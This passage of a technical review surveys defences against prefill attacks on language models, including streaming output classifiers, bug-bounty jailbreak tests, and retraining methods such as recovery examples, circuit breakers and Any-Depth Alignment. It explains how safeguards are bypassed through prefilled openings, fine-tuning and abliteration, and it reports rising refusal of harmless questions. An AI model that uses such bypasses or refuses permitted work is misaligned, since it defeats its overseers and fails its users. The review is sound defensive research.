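$$-\sum_{k=1}^{T} \Big[\, y \ln p_k + (1-y)\ln(1-p_k) \Big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the finished answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, $T$ is the answer's length, and $p_k$ is the classifier's estimate, after $k$ tokens, of the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. Later in training, the highest estimate so far in the answer gradually replaces $p_k$. This matches how the service uses the classifier, since the service can't take back a decision to stop an answer.

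Cunningham and colleagues describe a weakness of this kind of loss. Take two answers that open with the same harmless words, one of which goes on to become harmful. The loss over the shared opening is lowest when $p_k$ is 0.5, so training pushes the classifier to treat a harmless opening as a coin toss. For their newest system, they trained a probe on the activations of the model it protects and gave each token's term a weight:

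$$w_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where $z_k$ is the probe's score at token $k$ and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. If the score is −5 during a harmless opening and 3 once the harm is clear, the later token counts about 3,000 times as much. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In an answer that stays harmless, a single confident alarm gets nearly all the weight and a large penalty.

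They also averaged the score over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word would not set off an alarm. Averaging causes a delay. As an illustration, suppose the raw score jumps from −4 to 4 at the first harmful token and the threshold is 0. The average reaches the threshold only after eight harmful tokens, which is a good part of a sentence. (The deployed version uses a different running average, and its delay will differ.)

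To label each token in a harmful answer, the Qwen Team had several language models continue the text from that point. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate for the start of the harm. A large language model then judged the safety of the text up to that token, with instructions not to guess what would follow. The team marked the first token flagged by both checks as the start of the harm and labelled every token after it harmful.

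The team added the second condition because models may produce harmful text even after a harmless token. A prefill relies on the same tendency. After a harmful request, most continuations of "Sure, here is" might be harmful, but the phrase itself is not, so the judge would presumably label it harmless. A classifier trained on such labels learns to respond only once harmful content appears, so it would probably miss a generic opening.

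### The cost of repeated checks

Each check on a harmless answer is another chance of a false alarm. As an illustration, suppose that a classifier wrongly flags harmless text 0.1% of the time, and that it checks an answer 40 times. If the checks were independent, the chance of stopping a harmless answer would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{40} \approx 3.9\%$$

In a sample of conversations on Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found that answers averaged about 607 tokens. If a classifier checked an answer of that length at every token, and each check independently had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging it, about 46% of harmless answers would be stopped. To stop only 0.1% of harmless answers over 40 checks, each check could wrongly flag an answer only 0.0025% of the time.

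Real checks are far from independent, because each reads almost the same text as the one before. If all 40 always agreed, the total would stay at 0.1%. The true figure for such a classifier would normally lie between 0.1% and 3.9%, and finding it requires testing the classifier on whole answers.

To reduce false alarms, Qwen3Guard acts only if it flags two tokens in a row. If errors were independent, this would cut the 3.9% in the example to about 0.004%, but consecutive errors are much more likely than that in real text. Cunningham and colleagues instead set their thresholds by the share of whole conversations refused, aiming for 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This target accounts for repeated checks, but it requires a higher threshold for each check, so the classifier needs more evidence before it stops a harmful answer.

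False alarms would affect chemists much more often than the average user. The improved classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built to detect chemical weapons information wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, but 26% of the harder ones from GPQA.

### Tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by paying people to attack it. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. In automated tests, a later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. Compared with running the model without classifiers, it raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute.

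Another test used a sample of the participants' prompts to separate the effects of the two classifiers. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the safety-trained model, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The input classifier therefore stopped most of the attacks that the model let through, even though participants had designed them to get past a filter.

Sharma and colleagues also tested partial answers. Their system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts. Where the output classifier had stopped an answer, they cut the text at that token and had a language model judge whether the part a user would already have seen was harmful. It was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. This is good evidence that the classifier usually stops an answer in time. But the judge compared each fragment with a full answer from a model without safety training,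 so a fragment with one useful harmful sentence could have passed as harmless.

A mistake during the prototype test showed how much a late stop can matter. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the software had been sending users up to 128 more tokens, enough for several sentences, after the classifier was triggered.

The table compares the four systems Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious jailbreak here is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

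| System | Serious jailbreaks | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in computation is the clearest result. The last system's probe reuses calculations the model has already made, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the more compute-intensive classifier. The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, we would expect about four serious jailbreaks in 226,000 queries, and two or fewer would still occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The systems also protected different models, and some of the forbidden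 questions changed. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The probe also did well on its own. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of a stored set of jailbreaks got past it. But an alarm at any point counted as a successful defence, even if it came after the harmful part. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

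Neither paper gives a success rate for prefill attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report no test of prefilled answers, and Sharma and colleagues don't list prefills among the attack techniques in their main results. Their participants used the programming interface, and Claude models of that period accepted prefills, so some may have tried them. Li and colleagues' study comes closest to a field test, since a filter may have cut off some of Claude's prefilled answers.

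### Streaming classifiers for other models

Most open filters were built to read complete answers. A service can use one during writing by resubmitting the answer at intervals, but the filter then has to reread the earlier text at every check. For a 640-token answer checked every 32 tokens, it would read 6,720 tokens in total. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard processes each token once. Its average F1 score is about two points lower than that of the version that reads whole answers, which is a small loss for a classifier that can't see what comes next.

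To measure the delay, the Qwen Team had people mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 answers. In about 86% of the answers, the classifier first raised an alarm within the marked sentence. It can therefore usually stop an answer before a second harmful sentence, but the first may be complete by then. The classifier may help little when the model would have refused after that sentence anyway. It is more useful when the answer would never have turned into a refusal, as was the case for most answers from some of the models that Kim and colleagues tested.

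The classifier takes longer to detect harm in reasoning, which is where prefill attacks on several open models produced most of their harmful content. In 569 answers that included the model's reasoning, Qwen3Guard detected the harm within 128 tokens about 67% of the time. The team thinks reasoning is harder to judge because it is less structured. Both delay tests measured how the classifier handles partial text, but neither reported separate results for answers that an attacker had started.

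Other developers have tried to avoid labelling every token. *Kelp* (2025) describes a streaming classifier trained only on labels for whole answers, and reports higher F1 scores than Qwen3Guard's streaming version on most of its test sets. *NExT-Guard* (2026) evaluates several streaming classifiers and counts an answer as unsafe if the classifier raises an alarm at any point. This rule suits answers that begin harmfully and end in a refusal, because the refusal can't cancel an earlier alarm. But a high score under the rule doesn't show that the alarm came early enough to help.

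*PGuard* (2026), a more recent design, scores each token from the activations of the model writing the answer, much as Anthropic's probe does. To save computation, it can report a score only once every few tokens, on the grounds that harm usually shows in phrases and passages, not single words. This may delay an alarm by a few tokens, but PGuard still updates its internal record at every token, so it skips no text. It can also send flagged text to a slower classifier that reasons about it.

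Classifiers that read the model's activations probably have an advantage against prefills, because the activations already reflect the prefill. The classifier gets that context even without being given the attacker's text. But the harm signal that Yang and colleagues tracked weakened as the prefill got longer. Zhang and colleagues' Any-Depth Alignment, covered in the next section, also reads activations partway through an answer.

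### Models without a filter

These classifiers work only if someone runs them. Kim and colleagues point out that an output filter is hard to build into an open model that people use directly for text completion. The Qwen Team has released Qwen3Guard for anyone to use, so a company that hosts an open-weight model can easily add a filter. But a person running the same model on their own machine can leave the filter out, and then the only protection left is the refusal behavior the developer trained into the weights.

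## Training a model to stop partway through an answer

Refusals trained into the weights need to work even after a harmful answer has begun. Ordinary refusal training includes almost no examples of answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, so the obvious remedy is to add them. Other methods alter the model's activations, restart its turn, or make it decide whether to help before it replies.

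### Examples that begin harmfully and then refuse

Qi and colleagues proposed this remedy in 2024, in the paper that measured shallow alignment. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The method keeps the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and trains the model to write the refusal directly after them. If cleaning advice were forbidden, the combined text might read "The best way to lift a red I can't give cleaning advice."

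Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, reused the recipe and wrote its loss as

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The first term averages over 256 harmful examples. It has no factor for the harmful tokens, so the model learns to refuse after them without learning to write them. The second term is meant to keep the model useful, and covers ordinary requests $x'$, each with the original model's answer $y'$. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2, following Qi and colleagues. Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100.

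Because $k$ is random, most cuts fall inside a sentence. If sentences were 20 tokens long, only about one cut in 20 would come right after a full stop. The examples therefore contain many mid-sentence refusals, which ordinary training data lacks.

Fang and colleagues tested recovery training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Prefills of 10, 20 and 40 tokens succeeded against the original model 81.5%, 78.8% and 68.5% of the time. After the training, each length succeeded 0.6% of the time. Some attacks through the user's message also succeeded less often. The success rate of DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction, fell from 23.0% to 6.6%.

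The retrained model is one part of SafeThinker. A small classifier first sorts requests. When the classification is uncertain, the system combines the predictions of the original and retrained models. The full system stopped every DeepInception attack, but 3.3% to 5.5% of prefill attacks succeeded. The classifier often misclassified prefill attacks, so some probably reached the less resistant path.

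All three prefill lengths were within the range used in training. Zhang and colleagues tested longer ones as a comparison for Any-Depth Alignment. After 500 harmful tokens, models trained on recovery examples refused only about 40% of the time. The original models hardly ever refused, so the training does partly carry over to longer openings. Zhang and colleagues see an arms race in which deeper training only moves the point of failure.

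They blame a conflict between two kinds of training. Instruction training rewards smooth continuation, while recovery training rewards an abrupt change. In an experiment that supports this, they fine-tuned a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B for 50 steps on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions and answers. Its refusal rate after a 100-token prefill dropped from 90% to 10%. A company that adapts such a model to its own harmless data could therefore lose most of the protection without noticing, because the model might still refuse direct requests.

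However, refusals that came more than 50 tokens after the prefill didn't count, so the rates may understate how often recovery training eventually works.

### Reset tokens and circuit breakers

Yiming Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang behind Any-Depth Alignment) took a related approach in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*. They gave the model a reset token that it can write after starting a harmful answer. The text before the token is dropped from the answer, and the model begins again. *ShallowDefend* groups this method with recovery training.

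A reset token doesn't have to fit the grammar of the sentence it interrupts, which removes one obstacle to stopping mid-sentence. But the software has to act on the token. A service that has already shown the user the first half of an answer can't take those words back, and someone running the model locally can stop the software from ever choosing the token. None of the other defences in this section, including Any-Depth Alignment and SafeThinker, was compared with backtracking, so it is hard to say how well backtracking has held up.

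Circuit breakers, introduced in Zou, Phan and colleagues' *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), target a model's activations instead of its words. Training pushes the activations on harmful text away from their usual pattern and keeps those on harmless text close to the original. A harmful answer should then become incoherent, however much the model has already written, even if it never writes a refusal.

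Brugere and colleagues retrained eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with circuit breakers, using the published settings. They prefilled each model's answers and scored the harm from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.161 with circuit breakers and 0.339 without. On Qwen2.5-7B, the defence made almost no difference (0.098 compared with 0.101). On Mistral-7B, it kept harm very low across all the attacks, but only 62% of the model's answers were coherent.

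The failure on Qwen may come partly from the settings. Brugere and colleagues searched for better ones and raised the defence's combined score for safety and answer quality on that model from 0.459 to 0.763. *ShallowDefend* reports a similar problem with X-Boundary, a later method that also works on activations. One part of its training loss grows with the size of the activations, which was 182 in Qwen3-8B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen, that part outweighed the one meant to disrupt harmful text, and X-Boundary had no visible effect until the researchers rescaled it. A defence of this kind can therefore fail unnoticed when someone copies its settings from one model to another.

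### Any-Depth Alignment restarts the assistant's turn

Any-Depth Alignment (October 2025) makes use of the refusals that shallow training already produces. The basic version needs no further training:

1. The model writes its answer as usual, and the software pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens.
2. The software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds the tokens that open an assistant turn.
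3. The model writes up to 20 tokens from there.
4. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and ends the answer. Otherwise it throws the copy away, and the original answer continues.

In refusal training, nearly every refusal comes right after the tokens that open a turn, so the model learns to assess the conversation at that point. When the software adds those tokens again partway through a harmful answer, the model repeats the assessment with part of the answer now in its context. The tokens also mark a boundary where a refusal can begin, so the model doesn't have to break off a sentence to refuse.

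Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation by examining activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As answers grew longer, activations at the inserted tokens separated harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly, while activations at the last ordinary token separated them less clearly. In Gemma-2, features linked to refusal were nearly inactive through a harmful continuation, then became strongly active at the inserted tokens. This Gemma-2 result is only suggestive, since it comes from one prompt and the researchers had to use transcoders trained on the base version of the model.

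A second version skips the trial refusal and applies the simple classifier described earlier to the activations at the inserted tokens. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. The first column of figures shows the range across four sets of harmful requests.

| Defence | Refused or blocked after 500 harmful tokens | Harmless XSTest questions refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3% | 14.0% |
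| Recovery examples | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate filter | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Restarting the turn | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Restarting the turn, with the classifier | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

On the best-aligned models, restarting the turn produced refusals more than 95% of the time, including in Claude Sonnet 4 after 500 tokens. Restarting worked less well on Gemma, where asking the model about its own answer caught more attacks but also flagged more harmless questions. It also did poorly on a DeepSeek model with weaker refusal training, as we would expect from a method that relies on existing refusals. The classifier still worked on that model and stayed close to 100% on prefills of up to 2,500 tokens.

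These results probably overstate the classifier's performance somewhat. The harmful answers in its training data came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and the test prefills came from the same kind of model. The classifier could have learned some of that model's style along with the signs of harm. Attacks through the user's message help test this, because the protected model writes the harmful text itself. The classifier cut the success rate of these attacks against Gemma from over 50% to 2%, so it must detect more than the GPT model's style.

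The over-refusal figures for the restarting methods show how often the added check flagged an answer, so the 0.4% doesn't mean that Gemma itself stopped refusing harmless questions. The figure for recovery examples is ambiguous. The table lists 12.8% as an ordinary refusal rate, slightly below the original model's 14.0%, but the text describes it as the *increase* over the original, which would mean over-refusal nearly doubled. Yang and colleagues later compared restarting the turn with J-Anchor on a newer Gemma and found a much higher over-refusal rate for restarting than the earlier figure, but only under one of two judges.

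The classifier adds about 25 milliseconds per check, however long the answer is, because it reuses calculations the model has already made. A separate filter took nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token answer. More frequent checks would reduce the amount of harmful text that gets through. With a check every 100 tokens, the model could write about five 20-token sentences between checks.

### Consistency training

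Recovery training needs someone to supply a refusal for each harmful opening, whereas consistency training uses the model's own behaviour without the opening as the target. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to prefills.

They first give the original model a harmful request with no prefill and record its probabilities for the first token of the answer, $p_{\text{clean}}$. They then add a prefill of $k$ tokens. Let $q_j$ be the model's prediction after the first $j$ of those tokens. Training minimises the average KL divergence between the two:

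$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{\text{clean}},\, q_j\right)$$

Suppose the original model would have begun its answer with "I". Training then pushes the model towards "I" after "Sure", after "Sure, here" and so on through the opening, even where English grammar calls for another word. This directly teaches the model to interrupt itself. But it covers only one token, and "I" can begin a helpful sentence as well as a refusal. The researchers therefore add a small term to the training objective for writing complete example refusals, to keep the model from drifting towards compliance.

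They also tried matching activations in three parts of the network instead of matching predictions. This failed for prefills because the two inputs share only the prompt, and their activations already matched there, so the training had nothing to correct.

For training and testing, they used the ClearHarm requests and the 23 kinds of opening that Struppek and colleagues had catalogued. An abliterated Gemma model wrote the text of the openings. The researchers measured how much a prefill adds to compliance:

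$$\text{PAR} = P(\text{comply} \mid x, \text{prefill}) - P(\text{comply} \mid x)$$

Before training, prefill attacks on Gemma-3-27B-IT had a success rate of 0.52. After prediction-based training, the rate was zero across 50 prefill attacks on Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is a large effect, but if the 50 attacks were independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

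Scores on samples of MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, barely changed. Neither test uses prefilled answers, so the scores don't show whether the trained model would still complete a legitimate prefill, such as the opening of a JSON answer. The risk that it would refuse seems real because the training objective includes only harmful requests and refusals. A model could satisfy that objective by refusing whenever its turn already contains text.

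### INSEP and a pool of 86 openings

Brugere and colleagues include harmless answers in their training objective. Their method, INSEP, is mainly a defence against abliteration, and makes the refusal direction hard for an attacker to find. If $p$ is the position of a request's activation along the refusal direction, the method reduces

$$d = \frac{\left(\bar{p}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless}}\right)^2}{\text{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \text{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}$$

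The method measures the separation between harmful and harmless requests as the squared gap between the two groups' averages, relative to the spread within them. At each step, it trains on the requests that are easiest to tell apart. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the gap fell from 2.13 to 0.09, while the typical spread rose from 0.39 to 1.33. The two groups remained easy to separate along another direction, so the model still retained the distinction.

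Reducing $d$ alone could damage refusals or ordinary answers. The full objective therefore has four weighted terms:

$$\lambda_d \frac{d}{d_0} + \lambda_r \mathcal{R} + \lambda_c \mathcal{C} + \lambda_p \mathcal{P}$$

Here $d_0$ is the separability before training. The term $\mathcal{R}$ preserves the original model's refusals, and $\mathcal{C}$ preserves its answers to harmless requests. The last term, $\mathcal{P}$, is a version of Qi and colleagues' recovery training. It puts one of 86 agreeable openings after a harmful request and trains the model to write its original refusal. The openings range from terse to formal and include the starts of lists, headings and blocks of code. Choosing the opening at random each time makes it harder for the model to learn one phrase as a warning.

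The test used openings from outside this pool. Averaged over the eight models, the harm score after a prefill was 0.036 with INSEP and 0.339 without it. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP lowered the score from 0.101 to 0.022. When the researchers removed $\mathcal{P}$ and retrained, the score was 0.062, so about half the improvement came from the rest of the method. Removing $\mathcal{P}$ also raised the harm score after basic abliteration from 0.052 to 0.270, so training a model to refuse after a harmful opening apparently also makes refusal harder to remove by editing the weights.

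On Qwen, the method raised over-refusal only slightly, from about 5% to 6%, and left MMLU accuracy unchanged. But it needs the term for harmless answers, because without it over-refusal averaged 29% and only 59% of answers were coherent, with large differences between training runs. These failures are one reason to test models on ordinary prefills after consistency training.

Training on harmful openings doesn't always work. According to an appendix of the paper, a competing defence called ART also trains on them, but its harm score on Qwen2.5-7B after a prefill was 0.302, about three times that of the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues don't explain the rise. Another competitor, latent adversarial training, reduced prefill harm to an average of 0.003, below INSEP's score. But it refused 86% of harmless requests on Llama-3.2-1B, so its low score there is weak evidence that it can recognise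 harm.

### Deciding before the reply begins

*ShallowDefend* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Davis, is based on the premise that the start of an answer largely determines the rest, so it puts an explicit decision there. Before each reply, the model writes one line about what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm. It then writes COMPLY or REFUSE on a second line and replies accordingly.

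The researchers train this with reinforcement learning on conversations in which an attacker approaches a harmful request over several messages. They mix in an equal number of harmless conversations. Since they know in advance which are which, a simple rule can give the reward:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision matches the known label}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{reply is not empty}]$$

The second factor stops the model from earning rewards by writing only the right label. The model produces 16 attempts for each conversation, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A second version of the method adds a third option, redirecting the user safely, and uses a separate classifier to judge the final reply.

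The table shows results before and after training with the simple rule. The safety score is the average share of safe replies across five sets of multi-message attacks. XSB is another test of over-refusal.

| Model | Safe replies to attacks | XSTest refusals | XSB refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.9% → 90.4% | 10.0% → 20.4% | 30.0% → 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% → 93.4% | 7.2% → 26.4% | 15.6% → 56.8% |

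Training at least doubled refusals of harmless questions on XSTest, and both models came to refuse more than half of the XSB questions, although *ShallowDefend* calls the loss of helpfulness modest. The quality of ordinary conversation changed less, with Llama's MT-Bench score falling from 6.20 to 5.86 out of 10 and Qwen's rising from 6.08 to 7.36.

The researchers tested whether the written decision controls the reply by replacing it with their own in 104 test conversations. Forcing REFUSE made even the untrained models answer safely every time. Forcing COMPLY made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained ones stayed far safer, so training must also have made the reply itself more cautious. In a separate test with the judge-based reward, training without the decision line eliminated most of the gain, and the model did worse than the original against jailbreaks written by people.

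Forcing the decision is a kind of prefill, and an attacker with access to the assistant turn could do the same. The researchers also tried a longer prefill, in which they forced REFUSE, added the first tokens of a real harmful reply, and let the model continue. A handful of harmful tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama resisted better and weakened gradually, while the trained Qwen did only slightly better than the untrained version. *ShallowDefend* acknowledges that its defense, which is designed for attackers who control only the user's messages, doesn't hold against an attacker who can write freely in the model's turn.

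### Three questions about stopping partway

These methods differ most in at what point the model can stop, how well the training carries over to answer openings it didn't cover, and how a determined attacker can get around it.

| Method | Where it stops an answer | Openings unlike those in training | An attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | At any token, if the training carries over | Partly holds for much longer openings | Even harmless fine-tuning removes most of the gain |
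| Any-Depth Alignment | At a turn marker that the software inserts | Holds for up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text | The classifier version survives fine-tuning |
| Consistency training | At any token, if the training carries over | Training and test share 23 kinds of opening | Tested with fixed openings |
| INSEP | Tested only where a new line can begin | Holds for a separate pool of agreeable openings | Harmful fine-tuning removes it |
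| *ShallowDefend* | Before the reply | Holds for new kinds of multi-message attack | Tested with scripted attacks, and wears off under longer prefills |

The published results don't clearly show whether a retrained model refuses mid-sentence or finishes the sentence first, because the main scores count whether a model refuses, not where in the sentence the refusal starts. Fang and colleagues' test comes closest to answering this. They cut harmful openings after a fixed number of tokens, so most must have ended mid-sentence, and almost none of the attacks succeeded. The retrained model can evidently avoid a harmful answer even when the opening ends mid-sentence, but it could have finished some of those sentences harmlessly before it refused.

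Many of INSEP's training openings break off mid-sentence, but its test is less informative on this point. One kind of test opening ends with a colon and a line break, and the other is a heading made from the request. A refusal can follow either one grammatically. The test therefore shows that the model can refuse after an opening that has committed it to helping, but not that it can stop partway through a clause.

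The gains extend beyond the exact training material, whereas the model that Kim and colleagues trained to refuse incomplete prompts got worse on most untrained phrases. Using 86 varied openings instead of three phrases probably helps. But INSEP's new openings still express agreement, and they were fairly weak against some models. The undefended Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.101 for harm. Openings that named the topic worked much better than general agreement in Struppek and colleagues' tests, so they would make a harder test.

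Gautam and colleagues found that consistency training on ordinary jailbreaks, even without any prefills, lowered the success rate of prefill attacks on Gemma-3-27B-IT from 0.52 to 0.34. Training against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, also lowered the rate, although it used a different consistency method. A model can therefore learn some general resistance to misleading context. But training Gemma to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers raised the success rate of ordinary jailbreaks from 0.49 to 0.87, perhaps because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure.

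Fewer of the papers tested an attacker who responds to the defence. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on harmful answers, and the classifier version of Any-Depth Alignment still caught about 90% of prefills. This suggests that fine-tuning can change what a model writes while leaving much of its internal signal of harm intact. But the attacker in this test left the checks in place. Someone who controls the software can remove them, so the method suits hosted models better than downloaded ones.

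Protection built into a model's weights is included in every copy of the model, but an attacker can train it away. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.717 for harm with INSEP and 0.727 without it. The other defences that Brugere and colleagues tried scored between 0.705 and 0.790, so none did much better. They also noted that circuit breakers can withstand the removal of a single refusal direction but fail when an attack targets several at once.

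But an attacker could adapt to a defence without changing the weights, by trying new openings until one worked or by tailoring openings to the model, as Struppek and colleagues did. The prefill tests of all five defences used text prepared in advance, so the low attack success rates measure resistance to known openings, not to a search for new ones.
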